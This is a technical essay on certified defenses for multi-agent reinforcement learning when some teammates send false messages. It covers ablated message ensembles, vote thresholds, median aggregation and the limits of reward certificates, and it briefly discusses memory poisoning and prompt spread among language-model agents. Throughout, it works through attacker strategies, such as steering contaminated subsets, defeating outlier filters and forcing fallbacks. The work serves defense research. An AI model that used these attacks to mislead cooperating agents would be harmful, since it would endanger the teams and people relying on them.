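Language-model agents often store text in memory and consult it in later steps. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) studies how a false fact, once written to memory, becomes a premise each time the agent retrieves it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes how an attacker can also disguise an entry's origin, for instance by getting the agent to summarize the entry in its own words. In tests on eight models, these disguised attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defenses but never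 against Louck's design, which binds each entry to its origin when it is written.

Recording who sent each message would also help an ablated message ensemble. The agent could store messages by sender, and each run could then leave out every past message from the senders it excludes. With a recurrent network, this means keeping 28 states, one per pair of teammates. If the same two teammates are compromised for the whole episode, their messages never reach 15 of those states.

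A replay test can find leaks of all these kinds. The designer replays a recorded episode, keeping the agent's observations and actions the same but changing the content of the messages from two teammates. For each of the 15 pairs that exclude both teammates, everything that enters the network must be bit-for-bit identical at every step.

### Falsehoods that honest teammates repeat

An honest teammate may repeat a false claim it has heard. Suppose an attacker controls only one teammate, but it convinces two honest ones, and all three send the claim to an agent with eight teammates. Three of the agent's eight messages are now false, so only 10 of the 28 pairs of messages are free of the claim, instead of the 21 there would be if the hacked teammate alone had sent it.

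The theorem still holds formally when an honest teammate repeats a falsehood in good faith, but it loses much of its value. Sun and colleagues call a message benign if it comes from a benign agent and nobody has altered it, so the repeated falsehood counts as benign. The action certificate can then guarantee that the agent takes an action recommended by benign messages that are all wrong.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gave each agent in a team of language models part of the evidence and found that one lying agent with key evidence could badly damage the team's ability to recover the facts. Honest agents sometimes kept relaying the false evidence after the liar had left. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), malicious prompts can also spread from agent to agent and compromise them, so the assumption of a fixed number of bad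 agents may not hold for long.

Whether this can happen in a given team depends on what goes into the messages. Sun and colleagues' three test protocols give three different answers:

- In InventoryManager, a distributor reports what its own buyers requested. The buyers choose distributors at random whatever the distributors do, so no false message can affect an honest one.
- In FoodCollector, a teammate reports only food that its own sensors have detected. It cannot pass on a rumor, but a false message may lure it away from food that it would otherwise have reported. The attack can make honest messages rarer without making them false.
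- In the third task, nine agents each see small patches of a handwritten digit and exchange learned messages over five steps to identify it. Each agent feeds the average of the messages it receives into the recurrent network that writes its own next message. Falsehoods can spread through this protocol, and the attacker corrupts messages to every agent. From the second step on, every honest message may carry some effect of a false one.

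Sun and colleagues' good results on the digit task are therefore evidence that the method works in practice, but the clean-subset count does not explain them.

The simplest safeguard is to have teammates send only their own observations. Where agents must relay information, *When Truth Is Distributed* recommends distinguishing first-hand evidence from repetition. For example, an agent could require the original observer's signature on each claim and treat all copies as one message from that observer. Another option is the Certified Propagation Algorithm, which *Reliable Broadcast in Dynamic Networks with Locally Bounded Byzantine Failures* (2018) builds on. It applies to networks where messages travel through several machines. A machine accepts a message that comes directly from its source, and otherwise waits until f + 1 different neighbors have relayed it, where f is the largest number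 of bad neighbors a machine can have. This is the C + 1 rule again, and it stops a false message at the first honest machine.

### Attacks on several agents at once

Each agent can have its own action certificate even if the attacker targets all of them. The reward certificates are more restrictive because Sun and colleagues derive them for a single agent while the other agents follow fixed policies. If the attacker also misleads the teammates, they will act differently than they did in the clean runs used to calculate the guaranteed return.

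Benign actions can also conflict with each other. For example, two delivery robots might meet at a narrow doorway, each with eight teammates and C = 2. For each robot, eight of the 15 clean pairs produce votes for going first and seven produce votes for waiting. The attacker steers all 13 contaminated pairs toward going first, bringing that action to 21 votes. Both robots go first and collide, even though each has a valid certificate that its action is benign.

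For discrete actions, the proof extends to a whole team in a weaker form. Suppose that every agent's action is certified at every step, all histories are clean, and honest messages contain only first-hand observations. Then each agent's base policy would take the same action on some clean subset, so the team could have produced the whole episode without an attack if each agent had drawn those subsets. The team's return is therefore no lower than the worst return over all such draws. But that worst case covers every combination of draws by every agent, and at the doorway it includes the collision. For continuous actions, the guarantee allows for some loss of return, and the allowance would have to grow with the number of agents under attack.

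This matters more when the agents' work is closely linked. In InventoryManager, one distributor's restocking affects neither the others' rewards nor their messages, so each distributor's guarantee holds even if the attacker targets all ten. In FoodCollector, a teammate that has been lured away finds less food for the others. Sun and colleagues measured a single victim in both tasks, so their results don't cover attacks that mislead the whole team. Robots that carry a load together or share a road are more tightly linked than the agents in either task. Their designer should run the simulation with every robot under attack and measure the team's return as well as one victim's.

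## Choosing the subset size and training the policy

After settling n and C, the designer chooses the subset size k. This choice has to come before training, because the base policy learns to act on exactly k messages.

### The clean-majority condition

Sun and colleagues require more than half of all the subsets to be clean:

$$\binom{n-C}{k}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}.$$

This clean-majority condition is Condition 4.7 in their preprint and Condition 2 in Sun's dissertation, *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which contains a later version of the work. It involves only n, C and k, so a designer can check it before training. The condition is sufficient for the action certificate when actions are continuous, but for discrete actions the certificate also depends on the vote counts. Without a clean majority, an attacker who can steer every contaminated subset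 toward one bad action can prevent any certificate.

Setting k = 1 always satisfies the condition. Each subset is then a single message, so n − C of the n subsets are clean. That is more than half exactly when C < n/2, which holds under the threat model.

Larger subsets are harder to keep clean, and each additional message reduces the clean share proportionally more than the one before. For n = 8 and C = 2:

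| k | Subsets | Clean subsets | Clean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | 36% |
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 21% |
| 5 | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| 6 | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

An agent with eight teammates, two of whom may be lying, can therefore read messages in pairs but not in threes. The clean share falls as k grows, so the condition holds for exactly the values of k up to some maximum. The next table gives this maximum, with a dash where C is not below n/2.

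| Messages received (n) | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 19 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | – |
| 29 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 99 | 49 | 28 | 20 | 12 | 6 |

More than half of the subsets must contain no false messages. With eight messages, one of them false, exactly half of the subsets of four are clean (35 of 70), so the largest allowed subset size k is 3.

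The numbers k and C are interchangeable in this calculation. The clean share is the chance that k messages drawn at random avoid the C that the attacker corrupted, and this chance stays the same if the two numbers swap places:

$$\frac{\binom{n-C}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\frac{\binom{n-k}{C}}{\binom{n}{C}}.$$

With 29 messages, subsets of five tolerate three false messages and subsets of three tolerate five. A designer with no good estimate of C can therefore choose k to suit the task and then calculate how many false messages the ensemble tolerates.

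Sun notes that an upper bound on C is sufficient, because fewer false messages leave more clean subsets. But overestimating C requires a smaller k, so each subset contains less information. With 99 messages, setting C to three when at most one message can be false reduces the largest k from 49 to 20.

The designer also has to use the correct n. Suppose one honest message out of eight is lost and the agent forms pairs from the other seven. If two of those seven are false, only 10 of the 21 pairs are clean and the condition fails. If messages can get lost, the designer should calculate k for the smallest number of messages the agent may receive.

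### What a larger team allows

A larger team does not always allow larger subsets. Suppose the attacker controls a fixed share p of the senders, so that C = pn. When the clean share is written as a product of k factors, the first factor is 1 − p and all the later ones are smaller. The clean share is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, and it approaches this value in a very large team. A clean majority requires

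$$k<\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

This limit doesn't depend on team size. If 10% of the senders are compromised, the limit is 6.58, so the policy can read at most six messages at a time, whether the agent receives a hundred or a million. At 25%, it can read at most two. Above about 29.3%, it can read only one (k = 1).

The result is different if C stays fixed while the team grows. Swapping k and C turns the clean share into a product of C factors, of which the largest is 1 − k/n. The same reasoning gives

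$$k<n\left(1-2^{-1/C}\right),$$

so k can grow in proportion to n. For one false message the limit is n/2. It is about 29% of n for two false messages, 21% for three and 6.7% for ten. The largest whole number below this limit matches every entry in the table above, but the formula is only an upper limit and can be slightly too generous. For n = 7 and C = 2 it gives 2.05, although pairs fail.

How far k can increase as the team grows depends on how the attacker gets in. An owner who plans for one hacked robot can add honest robots and let the policy read more messages at a time, until there are too many subsets. If each new robot is as likely to be compromised as the existing ones, C grows with the team and k soon stops increasing.

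### The training loop

During training, each agent chooses its action at every step based on k randomly drawn messages and its own history. The learning algorithm stores the outcome and uses it to update the network.

Sun and colleagues mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They also combined the method with QMIX, which estimates the value of the team's joint actions. Neither algorithm had to be modified, because the method only makes the agent's input smaller and noisier. In FoodCollector, the agent's own observation has 93 numbers, and with k = 2 the messages add 16 more instead of 64.

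All nine FoodCollector agents shared one small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training took 500 rounds of 4,000 steps, or two million steps. Each pair of teammates comes up about once every 28 steps, so it would appear around 70,000 times. Random sampling also shuffles the messages, which keeps the policy from relying on their order.

During training, the agent draws a new subset at every step instead of keeping one for the whole episode. This matches deployment, where different subsets may decide the vote at successive steps and lead the agent into situations it would never reach by listening to the same two teammates throughout.

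Adversarial training, the main alternative that Sun and colleagues tested, alternates between training an agent and training an attacker to mislead it. In FoodCollector, they switched between the two every 200 rounds, for ten iterations. An ablated message ensemble doesn't need adversarial training because its protection comes from counting subsets at deployment. Its base policy isn't trained to resist false messages, and a single one in its input may mislead it completely.

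PPO picks actions partly at random during training to explore. At deployment, the base policy should always choose the same action for the same input, for example the most probable one, because the certificates treat the policy as a fixed function.

Sun and colleagues suggest that training could also encourage the policy to choose the same action from different clean subsets. Agents that learn what to send could learn to send messages that overlap more. The training objective would still have to include the return, because otherwise the policy could achieve perfect agreement by ignoring all messages.

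The preprint's pseudocode is a better basis for implementing the method than the pseudocode in Sun's dissertation. In the dissertation, the deployment pseudocode repeats the training loop, and both the training and deployment versions contain a line that updates an "adversarial critic", which is part of an attack from an earlier chapter.

### More information or more tolerance

At k = n, the only subset contains every message, so the method reduces to the undefended policy. At k = 1, the method tolerates the most false messages, but no run of the policy can combine reports from two teammates.

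How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose each teammate can tell an agent only the direction in which it sees a target. The agent needs directions from two different places to locate the target, because one direction only narrows the position to a line. A policy with k = 1 never receives both, and voting afterwards cannot recover the position unless the agent has seen the target itself.

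In InventoryManager, small subsets do less harm. With k = 2, the base policy estimates demand from its own requests and two other agents' reports, which together cover about 90 of the 300 requests. Its sampling error is about 1.8 times as large as with all 300. But every report appears in some of the 36 pairs, so taking the median over the pairs reduces this error somewhat.

The subset size k should therefore be at least the number of messages an agent must combine to make a good decision. If that number exceeds the largest allowed k, no subset size will work, and the designer has to put more information into each message or plan for fewer false ones.

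Sun and colleagues recommend the largest k within the allowed range. They suggest a smaller k if robustness matters more, and a k above the limit if performance without an attack matters more. In their experiments they used k = 2, the largest allowed value for C = 2 with either eight or nine messages. When they varied k, they found the expected trade-off.

For continuous actions, the advice makes sense if the estimate of C is reliable, because a smaller k gives the policy less information without strengthening the stated guarantee. But the largest k often leaves no margin if C is underestimated. With 99 messages and C = 2, the largest k is 28. If the attacker sends a third false message, only 36% of the subsets are clean, whereas with k = 20 the guarantee would still hold.

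For discrete actions, the advice is more doubtful, because the winning action needs more votes than there are contaminated subsets. With n = 8, C = 2 and k = 2, if all 13 contaminated pairs vote for another action, 14 of the 15 clean pairs must agree. With k = 1, only three of the six honest messages need to agree.

The same problem arises in larger teams. With 29 messages and C = 3, 81% of the clean subsets must agree under the worst attack if each subset has five messages, compared with 41% for three messages and 15% for one. Larger subsets may agree more often because each contains more information, but they have to agree much more often to reach the higher threshold. A designer who wants certificates for discrete actions should try smaller values of k in the simulator before settling on the largest.

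### Training policies for several subset sizes

Sun and colleagues also propose training one base policy for each of several values of k and choosing between them during deployment. Their instructions for choosing conflict, because in the main text they recommend a smaller k when the agent needs more robustness, but in an appendix they recommend a larger k when the winning action has too few votes.

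The advice in the appendix can work if votes scatter because each subset contains too little information. In the target example, single directions might produce eight different guesses, while pairs would mostly agree. But the required number of votes also rises, from 3 out of 8 at k = 1 to 14 out of 28 at k = 2. If votes scatter because attackers are changing some of them, a larger k lets those attackers affect more subsets, so reducing k is the safer default.

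An action certificate can still hold when the agent switches between policies, because the agent can check each policy's votes separately and use any policy whose winning action passes. Even if the attacker influences which policy passes, that policy picks the chosen action on at least one clean subset. The reward certificate would have to be extended to cover episodes that mix several policies. Each additional k also requires another training run, so this version loses the advantage of training only one network.

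### Removing suspicious messages first

If the agent could remove some false messages before forming subsets, it could use a larger k for the rest. Sun and colleagues propose a filter that uses a separate base policy trained with k = 1. The agent runs this policy on each message alone to find the action $a_j$ that message j suggests. It then scores the message by its distance from the median suggestion:

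$$\beta_j=\left\lVert a_j-\operatorname{median}(a_1,\ldots,a_n)\right\rVert_1,$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all components of the action. In their test, two hacked agents and six honest ones sent messages for twenty episodes, and the hacked agents had higher average scores.

With 29 messages and C = 3, the largest allowed k is 5. Removing one false message leaves 28 messages, two of them false, and raises the largest allowed k to 8. At k = 8, 50.3% of the subsets are clean, which only just satisfies the condition.

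If the filter removes an honest message instead, three of the remaining 28 messages are false, and only 35% of the subsets of eight are clean. The agent chose k = 8 assuming that two false messages remained, so the guarantee no longer applies. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the filter's accuracy.

An attacker who knows about the filter can make such mistakes more likely. Suppose an agent with eight teammates is choosing its speed. Five honest messages give speeds of 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44, and a sixth, from a teammate that has seen an obstacle, gives 20. The other two messages are false, and both give 45. The median is 42.5, so the filter removes the warning, which has a score of 22.5, and keeps the false messages, which each have a score of 2.5. If the agent then assumes that one of the remaining seven messages is false, it may use k = 3, for which only 10 of the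 35 subsets are clean.

Yu and colleagues weight messages by reliability instead of removing them, partly because there is no obvious cutoff score for removal. Their defense turns each message into a set of preferences over actions, multiplies these by a weight between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. Every message with a weight above zero still influences the decision, so there are no clean subsets to count and the defense has no comparable certificate.

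A designer can still use a filter safely by assuming that every message it removes was honest. After each removal, the agent reduces n by one but leaves C unchanged. With 29 messages and C = 3, the largest k is still 5 after one removal. If the removed message was false, 67% of the subsets are clean. If it was honest, 54% are, so the guarantee holds either way. In a smaller team with eight messages and C = 2, removing one message lowers the largest k from 2 to 1.

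The agent can also remove a fixed number of messages, which avoids having to choose a cutoff score. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) does this for teams of language models in which some members may be malicious or unreliable. Each agent assumes that at most F of its neighbors are bad. It writes its own answer, scores its neighbors' answers, discards the F lowest-scoring ones and uses the rest to revise its own.

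If this rule were combined with an ablated message ensemble, an agent with 29 messages would always drop the three most unusual ones. If all three dropped messages are false, every remaining subset is clean. If all three are honest, three of the remaining 26 are false, and 51% of the subsets of five are still clean. The agent keeps its guarantee at k = 5 either way, but even when nobody is attacking, it discards three messages, which are likely to include any warning that only one teammate can give.

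Comparing copies of the same message gives a filter better evidence than looking for unusual suggestions. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that exchange network parameters while they learn, over links that an attacker can tamper with. It warns that false messages close enough to the others to pass a filter can still bias the result, as the two suggestions of 45 would. In its method, agents relay what their neighbors sent them, so a receiver can compare copies of one message that arrived by different routes. This can expose tampering on a link, but not a hacked teammate that sends everyone the same false message, because the copies will match.

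## Voting on discrete actions and checking the certificate

An agent with discrete actions lets every subset vote, then checks whether the winning action has more votes than the attacker could have supplied.

### The vote and its threshold

Write τ for the agent's own history, π for the base policy and $m_S$ for the messages in a subset S. The number of votes for action a is

$$u_a=\sum_{S}\mathbf{1}\left[\pi(\tau,m_S)=a\right],$$

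where the sum runs over all subsets of k messages and each term is 1 if the base policy chooses a on that subset and 0 otherwise. The agent takes the action with the most votes and breaks ties by a fixed order. It then compares the winner's total, $u_{\max}$, with the number of subsets that C false messages can contaminate:

$$u_{\max}>\binom{n}{k}-\binom{n-C}{k}.$$

Sun and colleagues call this requirement "confident consensus" (Condition 4.5 in their preprint). Their Theorem 4.6 guarantees that any action that meets it belongs to the benign action set, the set of actions that the base policy would choose given some subset of the uncorrupted messages.

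At most $\binom{n}{k}-\binom{n-C}{k}$ subsets contain a false message. If the winning action has more votes than that, at least one of its votes came from a subset with no false messages. The base policy received the same input on that subset as it would have without an attack at that step, so it would have chosen the same action.

With n = 8, C = 2 and k = 2, there are 28 pairs and 13 of them are contaminated, so the winner needs at least 14 votes. Suppose that in FoodCollector north gets 16 votes, northeast 7 and east 5. At least three of the votes for north came from clean pairs, so north is a benign action, although the agent cannot identify which votes those are.

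Under this condition the attacker can still influence the choice between benign actions, so Sun and colleagues' claim that the ensemble policy "ignores the malicious messages" is too strong. Up to 13 of the 16 votes for north may come from contaminated pairs, and north might have lost without them.

The attacker can also win outright if the honest teammates disagree. Suppose they have seen food in two places, so that 8 of the 15 clean pairs vote for north and 7 for east. The attacker wants the agent to go southwest, where there is only poison, and makes all 13 contaminated pairs vote for southwest. The voting rule selects southwest, although the agent can tell that the action has no certificate because it is one vote short of the threshold.

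### When there are only two actions

If the agent has only two actions, the winner always gets at least 14 of the 28 votes, so it always passes. The same is true for any n, C and k that give a clean majority, because the winner gets at least half of the votes and fewer than half of the subsets are contaminated.

This certificate rules nothing out when the benign action set contains every available action. Suppose a self-driving car must either brake or continue, and 13 of the 15 clean pairs vote to brake while 2 vote to continue. If the attacker makes all 13 contaminated pairs vote to continue, continuing wins by 15 votes to 13. The certificate is still valid, because two clean pairs voted to continue and the benign action set therefore contains both options. If all 15 clean pairs vote to brake, the car brakes whatever the attacker does.

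An action generally passes more easily when there are fewer to choose from. With k = 1 and C = 1, an action needs only two of eight votes, and with seven or fewer actions, some action must get at least two. A high share of certified steps is therefore weak evidence of safety in a task with few actions. The designer also has to measure how often the honest subsets agree.

### Guaranteeing the same action

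A stronger guarantee would be that the agent takes exactly the action it would have taken without an attack. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies this for agents that learn from recorded data, some of which an attacker may have falsified. The paper gives braking for pedestrians as an example of a decision that an attack must not change. Its method splits the recorded episodes into separate parts, trains one policy on each part and lets the policies vote on the action. Adding or removing one episode can change only one policy, so K such changes can alter at most K votes. Each altered vote can shrink the winning action's lead by at most two, so a lead of more than 2K guarantees the same action.

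This is the double-margin rule from image classification. It is practical for Wu and colleagues because their main experiments use 50 policies, so one falsified episode added to the data affects 2% of the votes. But when an agent votes over all the pairs that can be drawn from eight messages, one false message affects 7 of the 28 votes, or 25%.

For two false messages, the winner must lead by more than 26 votes out of 28. If 27 pairs vote for north and one for east, the lead of exactly 26 is too small, because the attacker could have moved 13 votes from one action to the other and produced a tie at 14. The agent therefore needs a unanimous vote. Levine and Feizi's version of the rule includes the tie-breaking order, so a 27–1 vote is enough if the order favors north over east.

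Even if we examine the subsets more closely, all 28 pairs of messages must still agree. For any two suspected senders, the 15 pairs that exclude both must favor the winner by more than 13 votes, which is possible only if all 15 agree. Every pair is among those 15 for some choice of suspects, so this condition applies to all 28.

The table compares the two promises for eight messages. The last column assumes that all the other votes go to one rival and that the tie-breaking order doesn't help.

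| C | k | Subsets | Contaminated | Votes needed for a benign action | Votes needed for the same action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 22 |
| 1 | 3 | 56 | 21 | 22 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 13 | 14 | 28 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The weaker promise is much easier to meet when honest teammates disagree, but it lets the attacker choose between their recommendations at every step. Suppose food lies to the west and to the east, and the clean pairs split 8 to 7 between the two directions. The attacker adds 13 votes to west on odd steps and 13 to east on even steps. The winner always has 20 or 21 votes, so every action is certified. The agent moves back and forth without reaching either piece of food, and it loses half a point per step, or 100 points over the 200-step episode.

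### From single steps to whole episodes

The reward certificate extends the promise to the return. If the winner passes the threshold at every step, then

$$\text{worst return under attack}\ \ge\ \text{worst return of the base policy without an attack}.$$

On the right-hand side, the base policy acts alone and hears k randomly drawn honest messages at each step, as it did in training.

To prove this, we start with any episode under attack. At each step, some clean subset led the base policy to the agent's action. If the base policy had drawn those subsets in a run without an attack, it would have taken the same actions and could have had the same episode. Every subset has some chance of being drawn, so the right-hand side covers this episode. Its return is therefore at least the worst return among the episodes covered.

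The preprint's version, Corollary A.1, also requires a clean majority of subsets. Sun and colleagues' workshop version omits that requirement, and the proof doesn't use it. With n = 8, C = 2 and k = 3, 36 of the 56 subsets are contaminated, so an action with 37 votes has at least one from a clean subset and is still benign. But only 20 subsets are clean, so the attacker can always keep a good action below 37 votes. The clean majority affects how often the agent can get a certificate but not whether the certificate is valid.

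The condition must hold at every step, which is difficult in a long episode. If each step of a 200-step episode had an independent 99% chance of passing, only about 13% of episodes would pass at every step. Wu and colleagues report the share of steps at which their same-action guarantee holds. For a reward certificate, a designer should also report the share of episodes in which every step passes, because a single uncertified action could make the episode fail.

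### How much the reward certificate guarantees

Sun and colleagues summarize the result by writing that an attack within the limits "cannot drop the reward of any agent trained with AME". The inequality doesn't support this, because it compares only the worst episodes on each side, not the averages.

The difference can be large. Suppose that at each of 200 steps, one of the 28 honest pairs leads the base policy to an action that loses a point. The other 27 lead to harmless actions, and at least two of them lead to the same one.

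Without an attack, the harmful action gets one vote and always loses, so the ensemble policy loses no points. The base policy, which draws one pair at random, takes the harmful action about seven times per episode. Suppose an attacker corrupts two messages outside the harmful pair and steers the 13 contaminated pairs toward the harmful action, giving it 14 votes. If the other 14 clean pairs split their votes among two or more harmless actions, the harmful one wins. It also passes the threshold, because a clean pair chose it. The agent can lose 200 points this way even though the certificate is valid at every step.

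The reward certificate is true in this example because the base policy also loses 200 points in its worst episode. But that episode requires the base policy to draw the one harmful pair 200 times in a row, and the probability of drawing it even ten times in a row is about 1 in 300 trillion.

Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the right-hand side by running the base policy during training. In the example, the worst of 10,000 such runs would typically lose about 19 points. A designer who took this as the guaranteed limit would underestimate the worst possible loss by a factor of ten. Sampling can make the policy look safer than it is, but never less safe, because the worst sampled episode can't be worse than the worst possible one.

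Randomness in the environment loosens the bound further. FoodCollector places the agents, food and poison at random, so the worst clean episode may be one with a hopeless starting layout. As stated, the corollary would allow an attacker to reduce every episode's return to that level. The proof supports a tighter bound because it matches each attacked episode with a clean one that has the same layout and chance events. A designer can therefore calculate the worst clean return separately for each layout.

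Finding that return requires a search instead of random draws. Wu and colleagues do this for falsified training data in deterministic environments. At each step, they calculate which actions an attacker could bring about, then follow every resulting branch to its end and take the lowest return. Mu and colleagues also use a tree search to bound a team's return. For an ablated message ensemble, the branches at each step would be the benign actions. If honest subsets are split between two actions at 20 steps, there are up to about a million episodes to check, which is feasible in a fast simulator but becomes impossible with 200 such steps.

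For longer tasks, a designer can train an opponent to lower the return by choosing which honest subset the base policy hears at each step. Any attack that leaves every step certified has the same effect as some choice of honest subsets, so the best possible opponent would also give a valid bound on the average return. A trained opponent may not be the best possible, so its result is only an estimate. But it would quickly find the harmful pair in the example, unlike random draws.

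### Checking the votes at run time

The agent can check the threshold at every step using only the votes and the designer's value of C. The attacker can't fake a pass, because the proof applies to the votes the agent receives, including the false ones.

The agent can also work out how many false messages its action would tolerate. When each vote comes from a pair of the eight messages, 8 votes are enough to tolerate one false message, 14 for two and 19 for three. The proof doesn't require most messages to be honest. If six of the eight are false, one clean pair remains, so a unanimous vote still includes an honest recommendation. Recording the number of tolerated false messages at each step is more informative than recording a pass or fail, since it shows how far the designer could have underestimated C without losing the guarantee.

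The check can fail when there is no attack, because ambiguous honest messages may scatter the votes. It can also pass when there is an attack.

Sun and colleagues point out that a designer can check the condition during training and try to train the policy so that the winner gets more votes. But getting 14 votes in a simulator without attacks does not ensure 14 under attack, because the attacker can take away up to 13 of them. For a certified action to win under every attack, at most one of the 28 honest pairs may disagree with the rest. If two pairs disagree, they involve at most four teammates, so the attacker can corrupt two of the others and leave the majority action with 13 votes. The right test in the simulator is to remove every combination of two teammates in turn and check that at least 14 of the 15 remaining pairs agree each time.

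### Looking at which subsets voted

The threshold uses only the number of votes for an action, but the agent also knows which subsets cast them. If three pairs with no message in common vote for north, two false messages can contaminate at most two of the pairs. At least one is therefore clean, so these three votes are enough to establish that north is benign.

More generally, an action is benign if, for any C messages, at least one subset that voted for it contains none of them. With eight messages and C = 2, the agent goes through the 28 pairs of messages that could be false and looks for a subset that voted for the action and contains neither message. If it finds one for every pair, the action passes. An action with 14 votes always passes, because any two messages appear in only 13 of the two-message subsets. Some actions with fewer votes also pass.

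The agent can then take the action with the most votes among those that pass. This protects it in the earlier attack, where southwest had 13 votes, north 8 and east 7. Southwest fails because the two false messages touch every pair that voted for it. At least one of north and east must pass. If two messages touched every pair that voted for north, there would be at least four other honest teammates, and all six pairs among any four of them would have voted for east. No two messages can touch all six pairs, so east would pass.

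The same reasoning gives a general condition. If the clean subsets vote for at most g different actions, at least one action passes whenever

$$n\ge(g+1)C+k.$$

To see why, suppose that all g actions fail. Then for each action there are C messages that touch all of its votes. Removing these gC messages and the C false ones leaves at least k honest messages. The clean subset they form must have voted for one of the g actions, but none of the removed messages touch that vote, which contradicts the assumption that the action failed.

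With eight messages, two of them false, the condition holds for pairs if the clean pairs support at most two actions. It also holds for subsets of four if the clean subsets are unanimous. Only 15 of the 70 subsets of four are clean, so an attacker who controlled the other 55 votes would easily win an ordinary vote. The requirement that most subsets be clean therefore limits k for the ordinary vote but not for this rule.

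The test needs no extra runs of the policy, but the number of groups to check grows quickly, reaching 3,654 for 29 messages and C = 3. The rule also changes which action the agent takes, so the experiments of Sun and colleagues don't measure how well it performs. It still lets the attacker choose between benign actions, so the pacing agent would still pace.

### What to do when no action passes

One response to weak votes is to switch to a base policy trained for a different subset size, k. Sun and colleagues suggest a smaller k in their main text and a larger one in an appendix. Either can work, depending on why the votes are weak.

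The smaller k helps in the attack with 13 votes for southwest. Suppose the agent switches to single messages (k = 1), and four honest messages lead to north, two honest ones to east and the two false ones to southwest. North now wins with four votes, above the threshold of three. The attacker's share of the votes has fallen from 13 in 28 to 2 in 8.

The larger k helps when single messages are too vague, for example when each teammate reports only a target's direction. If all 15 clean pairs agree on where the target is, the right action passes even under attack. But k = 3 is too large if the agent relies on the vote count, because the threshold of 37 exceeds the number of clean subsets. The appendix's advice is therefore sound only up to the clean-majority limit, unless the agent also checks which subsets voted.

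The agent can try both policies in 8 + 28 = 36 runs, so it doesn't have to find out why the votes are weak. If both produce a certified action, the action based on pairs is usually preferable because it uses more information.

Another option is to pool votes over several steps. Wu and colleagues found that this made their certificates stronger in the game Freeway, where the best action changes slowly, but often weaker in the game Breakout and in a highway-driving task. For messages, pooling W steps gives 28W votes, of which at most 13W are contaminated, so an action with more than 13W votes must have received a vote from a clean pair in at least one of those steps. But that vote may be out of date, because a turn that was right three steps ago may now lead into an obstacle.

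If no action passes the check, the agent can still take the action with the most votes, but it then has no guarantee at that step, and the reward certificate no longer covers the episode. Sun and colleagues defend this fallback by arguing that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that real attackers rarely know enough to steer every contaminated subset. The fallback may be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm.

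When mistakes have serious consequences, the agent needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the messages. The designer should assume that the attacker can trigger it often, because two dissenting clean pairs may be enough for the attacker to block a certificate under the vote count. Standing still is a poor fallback in FoodCollector, where the agent would lose 100 points per episode if an attacker kept triggering it, and stopping suddenly on a road can cause a crash. A separate policy trained to act on the agent's own observations is usually better. The attacker can force the agent to use this policy but can't influence what the policy does with a given history. The designer can then extend the worst-case search to cover the fallback by letting the opponent choose at each step between the honest subsets and the policy that uses no messages.

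## Taking the median of continuous actions

Counting votes works only if different subsets can choose exactly the same action. In the continuous version of FoodCollector, an action is an acceleration with two components, each a real number between −0.01 and 0.01. Two pairs of messages about the same food might lead to values of 0.0061 and 0.0063 for one component, and a vote would count these as different actions. The 28 pairs could easily produce 28 different actions with one vote each.

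Taking the mean avoids this problem but gives the attacker too much influence. With two of eight messages false, an attacker can move 13 of the 28 results from one end of the allowed range to the other, which shifts the mean by 46% of that range. If actions have no limits, one contaminated pair can move the mean any distance. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, had the same difficulty when certifying the boxes that object detectors draw around objects. They used the median instead, because extreme values hardly affect it.

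Sun and colleagues take the median of each component separately. With π for the base policy, τ for the agent's history and $m_S$ for the messages in subset S, component l of the action is

$$a_l=\operatorname{median}\{\pi(\tau,m_S)_l:\ S\text{ is a subset of }k\text{ messages}\}.$$

For an even number of values, such as 28, the median is the average of the two middle ones.

### Why a clean majority controls the median

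Suppose five runs recommend speeds, and three of them, from clean subsets, give 40, 42 and 47. The attacker can make the other two give any speed. The median is the third smallest value, so it could exceed 47 only if three values did, and only the two untrusted ones can. By the same argument, it cannot fall below 40. If the attacker sets both of its values to 1,000, the median is 47.

With 28 pairs, the middle values are the 14th and 15th smallest. If the 15th were above every clean value, the 14 values from the 15th to the 28th would all be contaminated, but only 13 are. For the same reason, the 14th cannot be below every clean value. Both values and their average therefore lie between the smallest and largest clean values. This range guarantee, Theorem 4.8 in the preprint, holds for every component whenever more than half of the subsets are clean.

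More than half of the subsets must be uncontaminated. If exactly half are contaminated and all of those give huge values, one of the two middle values is huge, and so is their average, which is the median.

In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, Jiang (2026) tested the same guarantee on simulated robots. Their controllers predict a short series of actions from each observation, so several predictions cover each timestep. Jiang replaced the usual weighted average of these predictions with a component-by-component median and corrupted some of the observations. At the 53,704 timesteps where some but fewer than half of the predictions were corrupted, the median never fell outside the range of the clean predictions, while the average did 81–93% of the time. When exactly half were corrupted, the median fell outside that range 71–84% of the time.

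The clean-majority condition doesn't depend on the votes, so the designer can check whether it holds before deployment, and the attacker can't block the guarantee at any step, although it can when actions are discrete. However, a certified discrete action is one the base policy would choose on honest messages, while the range guarantee only places each component of a continuous action between two such choices, which may be far apart.

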